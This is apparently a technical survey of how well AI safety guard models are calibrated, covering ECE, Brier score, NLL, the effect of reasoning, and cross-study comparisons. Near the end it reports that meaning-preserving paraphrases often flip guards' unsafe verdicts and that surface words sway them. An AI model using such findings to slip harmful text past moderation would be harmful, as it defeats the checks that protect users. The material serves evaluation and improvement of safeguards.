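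The best test of the scoring method itself comes from Lek and colleagues, who read the same trained model in both ways. Scoring the text instead of the verdict token raised the average F1 by 4.1 points. Most of the gain came from the two response datasets, where F1 rose by 8.8 and 7.7 points. The gain was less than 2 points on each of the three prompt datasets. The comparison probably favors scoring the text, because their training objective rewards the model for explaining the text and not for predicting the verdict. A model trained to give verdicts might have done better when scored by the verdict token. However, LLaDA-Guard also had a lower average calibration error than all 12 existing guards it was compared with.

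### Why reasoning spoils the score

Guards that reason before they answer still have logits for the verdict tokens, and a program can read them in the usual way. But the score is then conditional on the reasoning as well as on the text. If the guard has just written that a request seeks instructions for a weapon, the probability of "unsafe" will be close to 1, even if the case looked doubtful at the start. The proper unsafe score would be an average over all the reasoning the guard might have written, and a single run gives only one sample. Averaging over more runs would help little if, as Na found, they nearly always reach the same verdict.

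Chegini and colleagues tracked how the score changed during reasoning by cutting the reasoning short after each token and reading the score at that point. For one harmless prompt, the unsafe score started at 0.09 and ended at 0.99. Averaged over the false alarms, the score rose steadily toward 1 in each model they examined. Selection explains some of this rise, because a text only counts as a false alarm if its final score is above 0.5. But it doesn't explain why the scores ended near 1 instead of 0.6 or 0.7.

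They also measured recall at strict thresholds. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a public dataset of safety judgments with written reasoning and tested it on nine safety benchmarks. With reasoning, the model had a recall of 76.9% and a false-block rate of 15.3% at the default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold until the false-block rate was at most 1% reduced recall to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the same model had a recall of 40.0% at the same 1% limit, although its overall accuracy was lower.

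Na reports a similar collapse in GuardReasoner-VL, with 99.8% of scores at zero or one and only about a tenth of the guard's recall kept at a 1% false-block rate. The two results are not fully independent, since the same research group created GuardReasoner-VL and the dataset that Chegini and colleagues used for training. But Chegini and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model that they did not train further. Its average recall at a 1% false-block rate was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

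Extreme scores alone would not cause this, because if the order of the scores stayed the same, the operator could set the threshold at 0.9999. Some of the pile-up in Na's data may come from rounding. He ran his models in a 16-bit number format that has no values between 0.996 and 1, so if he also computed the scores in that format, different scores near 1 became identical. Chegini and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the scores on a logarithmic scale that spreads out values near 0 and 1, and they still found more harmless texts among the highest scores when the model reasoned. Reasoning therefore worsens the ranking at the top of the list, which a strict threshold depends on.

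It is less clear how much of the loss in recall comes from reasoning itself. Chegini and colleagues report that training on written reasoning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's recall at the strict threshold by 15.7% when it reasoned and raised it by 8.2% when it didn't. If these are percentage points, the untrained model's recall was almost the same with reasoning (about 29.5%) as without it (31.8%). Most of the trained model's gap between the two modes would then come from the training, perhaps because it taught the model to write arguments that always end in a firm conclusion.

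An operator can still get a usable score from a reasoning guard by reading the verdict logits before the reasoning starts. Na's earlier paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), suggests that this loses little, because the reasoning guard he tested overturned its initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from before and after reasoning to detect answers that the source material did not support. On one set of COVID-19 questions, the average had a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false-block rate, compared with 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. They do not report the same test for safety classification.

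On ToxicChat, adding a prompt instruction to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% false-block rate. The same model without reasoning still did better overall.

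## What calibration means and how it is measured

Researchers use "calibrated" to describe either a guard's unsafe score or its confidence, which is the probability it gives to whichever verdict it chose. A guard's confidence can be perfectly calibrated while its unsafe score is miscalibrated.

### Two definitions

An unsafe score s is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the texts that score p is harmful. If Y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

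P(Y = 1 | s = p) = p

With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.97 means an "unsafe" verdict with a confidence of 0.97, and a score of 0.08 means a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.92. Confidence is calibrated if a share p of the verdicts with confidence p is correct. This is the definition that Liu and colleagues use. If Ŷ is the verdict and c the confidence:

P(Ŷ = Y | c = p) = p

A guard with a calibrated score also has calibrated confidence. If 90% of the texts that score 0.9 and 10% of the texts that score 0.1 are harmful, verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, whether the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". Calibrated confidence does not guarantee a calibrated score, because confidence combines "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.

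A guard's confidence in its verdicts can be calibrated even when its unsafe score is not. Suppose a guard returns 100 "unsafe" and 100 "safe" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones are right. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 180 of the 200 verdicts, or 90%, are right. The unsafe score is 0.9 for the texts judged "unsafe" and 0.1 for those judged "safe", but only 80% of the first group and none of the second are harmful, so the score is 10 points too high for both. An operator who trusted it would expect 10 false blocks and 10 misses among these texts, but would get 20 false blocks and no misses.

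The errors cancel only because the two verdicts are equally common. If "safe" verdicts outnumber "unsafe" ones nine to one, accuracy at the same confidence rises to 98%, and the guard looks underconfident even though its behavior on each kind of text has not changed.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that confidence calibration is hard to interpret for decisions because it pools predictions of different classes. They propose top-label calibration, which requires the confidence to be accurate for each predicted class separately. For a guard with two verdicts, this is equivalent to calibration of the unsafe score, since the verdict and the confidence together determine that score.

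### Expected calibration error by hand

Few texts in a test set share exactly the same score, so researchers sort verdicts into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. If bin b holds n_b of the N verdicts:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

The ten prompts from the first section, at a threshold of 0.5 and with bins 0.1 wide, give this calculation:

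| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.640 | 0.140 | 0.028 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.785 | 0.285 | 0.057 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.9–1.0 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.024 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.154, or 15.4%. Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor. The formula ignores the direction of a gap, so underconfidence counts as an error just as overconfidence does. For example, the first bin contains the question about household cleaners, which the guard correctly allowed with a confidence of only 0.55.

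The same formula measures the calibration of the unsafe score if we bin texts by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of harmful texts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) defines ECE this way. In the example of the 200 verdicts, ECE is zero in the confidence version and 10% in the score version. Most ECE figures for guard models use the confidence version, so a low figure does not rule out errors that cancel each other out.

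### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar or point per bin. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, these fall on the diagonal, and those below it indicate overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits the diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) and points out that it shows calibration across the whole confidence range instead of reducing calibration to one number.

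The bars do not show how many verdicts they stand for, so Liu and colleagues print the distribution of confidence above each diagram. For several guards, most verdicts have a confidence between 90% and 100%. The last bar then matters far more than the others, and a large gap in the middle of the diagram may come from a handful of texts. Error bars also help, and *VOLTA* (2026) mentions a Python package, Calzone, that draws them.

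To choose a threshold, an operator needs the diagram for the unsafe score, with the share of harmful texts on the vertical axis. The 200 verdicts would form a single point on the diagonal of a confidence diagram, but two points below the diagonal of a score diagram, at scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

### Bins and small samples

ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. A single bin for all ten prompts gives 1.6%, because the average confidence (0.816) almost equals the accuracy (0.8). Two equal-width bins give 5.0%, and a separate bin for every prompt gives 26.4%. Liu and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1, but the confidence of a two-way verdict never falls below 0.5, so seven bins are always empty.

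Equal-width bins often leave most verdicts in the top bin and almost none in the others. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of verdicts. If we sort the ten prompts by confidence and put two in each bin, the ECE is 10.6% instead of 15.4%.

A small test set also makes ECE too high. Suppose a guard is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. In a bin of ten such verdicts, often seven or nine will be correct instead of eight, and these deviations don't cancel out because ECE uses the absolute gap. The expected gap is 9.7 percentage points with ten verdicts and about 1 point with a thousand, although the true calibration error is zero.

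Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias in expected calibration error (ECE) by simulating classifiers with known calibration. They drew samples of 200 from a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The result was consistently well above the true value of zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, so small test sets make well-calibrated guards look more like poorly calibrated ones. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) reports the same pattern. With large samples, ECE can instead be too low, because overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin cancel.

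Equal-mass bins reduced the bias in these simulations. Roelofs and colleagues also propose increasing the number of equal-mass bins only while accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. On ten image classifiers, this method picked the best of three recalibration techniques seven times, compared with three times for the standard ECE. Ten cases are few, but they show that the estimator can affect the choice of technique. Instead of using bins, *V-ECE* (2026) trains a separate classifier to predict whether the true frequency lies above or below each score, and a wrong prediction matters only in proportion to the gap between the two.

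Liu and colleagues split one set of responses by the chatbot that wrote them, which left 33 to 69 responses per chatbot. With so few responses, some of the variation in ECE they found between chatbots must be noise.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Equal-width and equal-mass bins gave almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) for every general-purpose model, and resampling the texts moved the figures by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Hu pools the benchmarks before computing ECE to limit small-sample bias, but pooling can hide real errors. For one open model, OLMo-2-7B, the pooled ECE is 12.7%, while the average over the separate benchmarks is 17.2%. Small samples probably do not explain this gap, because the two figures differ by at most half a point for the other four models in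 the main ranking. More likely, OLMo is overconfident on some benchmarks and underconfident on others, and these errors would partly cancel when pooled. Its ECE ranges from 3.9% on Aegis to 44.6% on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers.

### Errors split by true class

Hu also computes ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, has an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones. It flags 85% of the harmless texts, mostly with high confidence. OLMo's ECE is 31% on harmful texts and 6% on harmless ones, and it misses 54% of the harmful texts.

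A low ECE on harmful texts alone does not show that a guard is well calibrated, so Hu's description of Llama as "near-perfectly calibrated on harmful items" is generous. A guard that gave every text a score of 1 would have an ECE of zero on harmful texts, and a calibrated guard would do worse. For example, if 100 texts score 0.7, calibration requires that 70 of them be harmful. The guard calls all 100 "unsafe", so on the harmful texts its accuracy is 100% and its confidence 70%, a gap of 30 points. On the harmless texts its accuracy is zero, a gap of 70 points. Computing ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts therefore shows which kind of error a guard makes, but a perfectly calibrated guard would not get zero on either group.

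A test set with only harmful texts has the same flaw. The only calibrated score on such a set is 1, so the score version of ECE equals one minus the average unsafe score, however the scores are binned. If a guard's scores are all close to 0 or 1, this is roughly its miss rate.

Two of the seven prompt sets that Liu and colleagues used are of this kind: the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests and 239 prompts from HarmBench. On the HarmBench prompts, Llama Guard 3 misses 2.1% and has an ECE of 8.8%. Llama Guard 2 misses 11.3% and has an ECE of 30.3%, and the original Llama Guard misses 49.8% and has an ECE of 68.1%. ECE rises with the miss rate but exceeds it, because a correct "unsafe" verdict with a confidence below 1 also adds to ECE. The excess is suspiciously large for the original Llama Guard. Even if its confidence was 100% on every miss, its correct verdicts must have had an average confidence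 of 64% or less, although Liu and colleagues found that most of its confidences on another prompt set were above 90%. They may have measured the miss rate and ECE under slightly different settings.

WildGuard has the lowest average ECE on the seven prompt sets, at 14.4%. Without the two all-harmful sets, its average rises to 18.1%, and NVIDIA's Aegis Permissive has the lowest average, at 15.5%, down from 22.0%.

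Test sets with only harmless texts distort ECE in the opposite direction, by penalizing false blocks. Lek and colleagues' calibration average includes one such set, the harmless prompts in PHTest, which look dangerous on the surface. The smaller Granite Guardian model wrongly flagged 72% of these prompts and had an ECE of 65% on them. A mixed test set avoids both distortions, but its results apply only to traffic with a similar share of harmful texts.

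### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two other measures compare each unsafe score directly with the truth and need no bins. The Brier score, which Brier introduced in 1950, is the mean squared error. If s_i is the unsafe score of text i and y_i is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (s_i − y_i)²

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the true label:

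NLL = −(1/N) × sum of [y_i log s_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_i)]

On the ten prompts, the Brier score is 0.137 and the NLL is 0.398. Lower is better for both. A guard that gave every text a score of 0.5 would get 0.25 and 0.693.

The NLL penalizes confident errors more heavily than the ECE or the Brier score does. The guard wrongly gave the question about a frozen Linux process a score of 0.78. If it had given 0.999, the ECE with the same five bins would rise only from 15.4% to 17.0%, and the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.176, but the NLL would more than double, to 0.937. A single text can add at most 1 to the sum that is averaged to give the Brier score, but its contribution to the NLL has no limit and is infinite if the guard gives the true label a probability of zero. Evaluators therefore have to cap scores that round to exactly 0 or 1, and the cap can affect the result.

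On average, a guard gets the best possible Brier score and NLL by reporting the true frequencies. ECE lacks this property. *JUCAL* (2026) describes an "absurd" trick that replaces the confidence of every prediction with the classifier's overall accuracy. Our guard is right on eight of the ten prompts, so we set every confidence to 0.8. The verdicts stay the same and the ECE drops to zero, but the reviewer can no longer tell the doubtful cases from the clear ones. The trick worsens the Brier score to 0.160 and the NLL to 0.500.

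### Calibration and discrimination

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination, which is how well a classifier's scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones. Discrimination is separate from calibration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A hypothetical classifier that scores every prompt 0.1 is perfectly calibrated on this set, because 10% of the prompts are harmful, but its AUC is 0.5, the same as random ranking. Another that scores every harmful prompt 0.4 and every harmless one 0.3 has an AUC of 1 but is poorly calibrated, because all the prompts scored 0.4 are harmful and none of those scored 0.3 are.

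| Measure | Same score for all | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE | 0% | 33% |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| NLL | 0.325 | 0.413 |

The first guard gives every prompt a score of 0.1, and 10% of the prompts are harmful, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can only block everything or nothing. The second guard misses every harmful prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but makes no errors at 0.35. Yet the useless first guard does better on all three calibration measures, including the Brier score and the NLL.

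We can split the Brier score to see why. If a group of texts shares a score s and a share q of them is harmful, their mean squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is miscalibration, and the second is the error that remains because the guard gives harmful and harmless texts in the group the same score. The first guard's 0.090 consists entirely of the second term, which no adjustment of the scores can reduce. The second guard's 0.117 is all miscalibration, which mapping 0.4 to 1 and 0.3 to 0 would remove.

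Real models show the same separation in milder form. OLMo has the lowest pooled ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking but also the highest miss rate. Among the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues compared, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the highest average AUPRC but only the eighth-lowest ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had already found that the calibration of neural networks got worse even as they made fewer classification errors. The usual correction, temperature scaling, changes how extreme the scores are but not their order, so it can improve ECE without improving the ranking.

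### Confident errors

Lek and colleagues also report an overconfident error rate, the share of all texts that a guard misjudges with more than 90% confidence. They argue that deployed guards are especially sensitive to such errors, and ECE can hide them.

Two hypothetical guards each judge 1,000 texts. Guard A has a confidence of 0.95 in every verdict and is right on 900, so its ECE is 5%. Guard B has a confidence of 0.99 in 500 verdicts, of which 495 are right, and 0.60 in the other 500, of which 400 are right. B's ECE is 10%, and it makes 105 errors to A's 100. But if the operator sends every verdict with a confidence below 0.9 to a reviewer who corrects the mistakes, only five of B's errors remain, while all 100 of A's remain because none of its verdicts are reviewed. B's advantage requires someone to review 500 texts.

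Lek and colleagues' results suggest how much ECE can miss. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but NLLs of 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4's NLL is worse than the 0.693 it would get by scoring every text 0.5, even though most of its verdicts are right. A few extreme errors can cause this, because a score of 0.9999 on a harmless text adds 9.2 to the total loss, about as much as 13 texts scored 0.5.

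The overconfident error rate also has weaknesses. A guard whose confidence never exceeds 90% scores zero, however often it is wrong. The cut-off is arbitrary, since the rate includes an error at 0.91 but not one at 0.89. The rate also combines misses with false blocks, so a guard that confidently allows ten requests for weapon instructions gets the same rate as one that confidently blocks ten questions about recipes.

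## How well calibrated open guard models are

Open guard models are usually overconfident, and their calibration error depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the guard. Three studies from 2024 to 2026 report average expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 8% to 29%. In many of the confident errors, a guard labels harmful text "safe".

### The first measurements

Liu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of guard calibration in 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. Six of the guards judge both prompts and responses. The other three, which judge only responses, are MD-Judge, from Shanghai AI Lab, and two classifiers that the creators of HarmBench trained to score attacks on chatbots. Seven of the datasets contain prompts, four contain responses, and one contains jailbreak attacks. The team left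 out ShieldGemma because it judges text against only one policy at a time.

The table gives average ECEs in percent. The middle column is recalculated without the two prompt sets that contain only harmful texts, where ECE mostly reflects the miss rate.

| Guard | Seven prompt sets | Five mixed prompt sets | Four response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
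| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | – | – | 17.8 |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | – | – | 28.0 |

Every average is above the 10% that the team regards as poor. Llama Guard's average across all seven prompt sets fell from 28.5% to 16.1% over three generations, but it hardly improved on the five mixed sets, so most of the apparent progress comes from catching more of the harmful prompts in the other two.

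On the WildGuardMix test prompts, most verdicts by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The paper's appendix also lists Llama Guard 2 and the two HarmBench classifiers as overconfident, but not MD-Judge or the Aegis guards. The main text, however, describes Aegis Permissive as a milder case of the same trend.

The Llama Guard models mostly err toward "safe". On the WildGuardMix prompts, the original Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless prompts and missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.4% and missed 34.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that these guards are overconfident when they call a text safe. However, Llama Guard 3 erred toward "unsafe" on the HarmBench responses, where it wrongly flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones and missed 3.7% of the harmful ones.

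ECE also varied widely between datasets for the same guard. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

### Guards and general-purpose models on the same texts

Hu compared four guards with six general-purpose language models on the same balanced set of harmful and harmless texts, about 200 from each benchmark. The guards used their own templates and verdict tokens. The general-purpose models chose between A (flag) and B (do not flag), and Hu used the probabilities of the two letters as the score. This comparison leaves out one benchmark, a set of everyday moral judgments, because content-safety guards are not meant to judge those.

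| Moderator | False-block rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |

All four guards have a lower ECE than the average general-purpose model, but one model raises that average. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags almost everything, averages about 35% on these six benchmarks, while the other five models average about 17%. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest, gets about 14%, which is lower than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. Hu treats that result as only indicative because the model ran at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks. Still, dedicated guards seem to have a smaller advantage than the comparison with the overall average suggests.

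Llama Guard 3 is right about 80% of the time on these balanced texts and has an ECE of 15.5%, so its average confidence is at most about 96%. ShieldGemma has low recall because its policy covers only four types of harm, so it misses most of the harmful content in BeaverTails. An operator with the same policy would not count all of these as misses, and ShieldGemma's ECE would be lower.

Some of the errors may also be disputes over labels. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 texts without seeing the original labels. Cohen's kappa between their labels and the original ones (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the texts from Aegis.

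### Stated confidence

Hu also prompted the six general-purpose models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. For every model, the stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities, with an average of 11% compared with 20%. The ECE was 4.0% compared with 12.7% for OLMo-2-7B, and 18.9% compared with 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

However, the token probabilities separated correct verdicts from wrong ones better than the stated scores did for all six models. This fits the finding by Chegini and colleagues that stated scores did worse at strict thresholds. One possible explanation is that a model often states a score of about 8 out of 10 whether the text is easy or hard. If it is right about 80% of the time, its ECE is low, but its scores don't help a reviewer choose which verdicts to check.

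The comparison does not include the four guards. Llama Guard and most other guards learn to output a label in a fixed format, so their stated confidence may behave differently.

### LLaDA-Guard and twelve other guards

Lek and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, testing 13 guards on seven datasets: three of prompts, three of responses and the harmless prompts in PHTest. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, was trained on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, neither of which is among the test sets. The third column is recalculated without PHTest.

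| Guard | ECE | ECE without PHTest | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 8.8% | 7.7% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 9.5% | 9.8% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 10.9% | 8.8% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 11.8% | 8.9% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 11.9% | 11.7% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 12.6% | 9.7% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 12.7% | 13.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
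| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 12.2% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 14.2% | 12.2% | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 16.1% | 16.7% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 16.6% | 13.6% | 0.136 | 0.52 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 19.8% | 22.0% | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 25.8% | 19.2% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE on all three averages, but its 8.75% is less than one point below that of Llama Guard 3, a model from 2024. It has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, and a different guard wins each of the others. Its average is low because it does reasonably well on all of them. Lek and colleagues emphasize the gap between their model and the largest Qwen3Guard (13.84%), which had the best average AUPRC, and conclude that LLaDA-Guard is in a calibration tier of its own, but the table supports a weaker claim.

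Qwen3Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 27% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 24% on PHTest when tested in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe. The extra false blocks in this mode help explain these figures. The looser mode might give different results.

Larger models are not reliably better calibrated. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version has a lower ECE than the versions with 2 and 27 billion.

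### Why the same guard gets different figures

Estimates of the same guard's calibration error differ across the three studies. For Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues report an average ECE of 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses, Hu reports 15.5%, and Lek and colleagues report 9.5%.

Different test sets explain only part of this. Liu and colleagues report ECEs for Llama Guard 3 of 14.5%, 13.9% and 13.9% on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation dataset and XSTest, whereas Lek and colleagues report 7.7%, 7.1% and 7.7%. The guard's verdicts were apparently the same, since the error rates in the earlier paper imply an F1 score of 88.4 on XSTest, the same score the later paper reports.

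The later figures are more plausible. If a guard is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE cannot exceed the error rate. Llama Guard 3 is wrong on 9.6% of XSTest, yet its ECE in the earlier study is 13.9%. ECE exceeds the error rate in 13 of the 15 results for the three Llama Guards on mixed prompt sets. Either these guards are also underconfident on many texts, or the study computed the confidences and the error rates under different settings. The difference is too large to come from the number of bins alone. The earlier figures are therefore better for comparing guards than for judging the size of their calibration errors.

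ECE also depends on the class balance of the test set. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags 5% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and misses 50% of the harmful ones. Because only 13% of the prompts are harmful, its overall error rate is 11%. If half were harmful, the error rate would be 27.5%. The guard's ECE would rise too, because it is nearly always very confident.

Missed harmful texts therefore count more heavily against a guard on Hu's balanced benchmark than they would in ordinary traffic. If 1% of the traffic were harmful and the error rates in that study held, Aegis would be wrong on 19% of texts and Llama Guard 3 on 5%. Aegis would then probably have the higher ECE, reversing the order in the table.

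Training on a benchmark's own data seems to matter less. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name, but excluding the overlapping results raises the guards' average ECE in Hu's study only from 12.5% to 13%. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE was 19.7% on the WildGuardMix prompts, far worse than its 5.0% on XSTest.

The choice of benchmark makes a larger difference. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, no guard has an ECE below 10% on BeaverTails, but 12 of the 13 are below 7% on XSTest-Response, a set of replies to the XSTest prompts. A guard with nearly constant confidence has an ECE close to its error rate, so it looks badly calibrated on a benchmark whose labels don't match its policy well.

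The studies all find that strong classifiers can have poor calibration. They also agree that WildGuard is better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 if we leave out PHTest, where WildGuard wrongly flags 23% of the prompts.

### Measurements of newer guards

The comparison by Lek and colleagues seems to be the only independent calibration measurement of Llama Guard 4. The model's ECE is 12.7%, worse than its predecessor's 9.5%. As of October 2026, no independent ECE against labeled harmful content seems to exist for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian 4.1 or Nemotron 3 Content Safety.

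*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, but instead tested how well guards could predict, from the first 5 to 20 tokens of a chatbot's reply, the probability that the finished reply would be harmful. The paper estimated the true probability by having the chatbot continue from the same point 16 times and a judge model label each result. If the judge labeled 4 of the 16 replies harmful, the target was 0.25.

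A guard that is perfectly calibrated on finished replies could do badly on this test because its makers did not train it to predict how a reply will continue. The targets are also rough. When the true probability is 0.25, an estimate from 16 samples has a standard error of about 0.11. Huang and colleagues trained their own guard, ProbGuard, on such targets, and it had an ECE of 2.5% on one combination of chatbot and dataset, against 9.8% for the strongest competitor. So a guard can learn to forecast how replies will turn out, but this test is weak evidence of how well gpt-oss-safeguard is calibrated in ordinary use.

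The other low figure from 2026 also comes from the guard's own developer. Na reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, which uses a classification head instead of a verdict token.

### Hard labels as a cause

Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence, including hard labels, which mark each training text as either safe or unsafe. Developers typically train guards to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a text labeled "unsafe", this loss is 0.105 at a score of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making scores more extreme, even after the guard classifies every training text correctly.

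Training on majority votes makes this worse. Suppose 70% of annotators consider a certain kind of text harmful. A score of 0.7 minimizes the loss if the training data contains each annotator's label, but a score of 1 minimizes it if the data contains only the majority's label.

The evidence that training on annotators' disagreement improves calibration comes mainly from other fields. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an image experiment in which training on every annotator's label gave better calibration than training on one combined label. ProbGuard was trained on fractional targets and has a low ECE, but this doesn't show how much the targets helped. Its test used the same kind of target, and the guard also reads the chatbot's token probabilities instead of only its text. A proper test would train the same guard on the same texts twice, once with hard labels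 and once with the share of annotators who chose each label. Nobody seems to have published that test for a guard model.

Na trained ResponseGuard only on hard safe/unsafe labels, and its confidence still roughly matched its accuracy. This is evidence that hard labels are not enough to cause severe overconfidence.

### A single verdict token as a cause

Lek and colleagues blame training a guard to predict only the verdict token, which they think lets it become very confident as soon as it finds a few suspicious fragments. LLaDA-Guard's lower ECE is consistent with this argument.

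However, LLaDA-Guard also differs from the other guards in its base model and training data, and it averages several passes for each score. The team compared both scoring methods on the same trained model, but only on AUPRC and F1, so the comparison doesn't show whether the change of method improved calibration. To find out, the team would need to train a second model on the same data to predict verdicts.

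Other results suggest that verdict training is at most part of the cause of overconfidence. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested are overconfident, although their developers did not train them specifically to give safety verdicts. MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards are trained to give verdict tokens, yet they are the three models that Liu and colleagues list as not overconfident.

### Surface cues as a cause

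A guard may also rely on words or phrases that often appear in harmful texts, and become confident that a harmless text containing them is harmful. Liu and colleagues tested this with almost empty prompts. Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was a single space and 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe". The probability fell from 90.5% to 53.1% for Llama Guard 3, and only from 99.5% to 92.0% for WildGuard.

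They also tested the Llama Guards on blank responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

These tests show that guards react to cues, but not that the cues cause poor calibration. Aegis Permissive reacted strongly to the word "unsafe", with a drop from 53.1% to 16.5%, yet it has the lowest average ECE on the five mixed prompt sets. WildGuard reacted least and has the second-lowest average ECE.

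Lek and colleagues found a similar pattern on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Granite Guardian's false alarms had an average confidence of only 61% to 71%, so the suspicious words caused errors without much overconfidence.

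Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, came closest to a direct test, because they reduced a guard's sensitivity to wording and then measured its calibration. In one of their examples, a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41.

One study used a language model to paraphrase responses and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, then tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had rated clearly unsafe had at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with fewer than 1% of those rated clearly safe.

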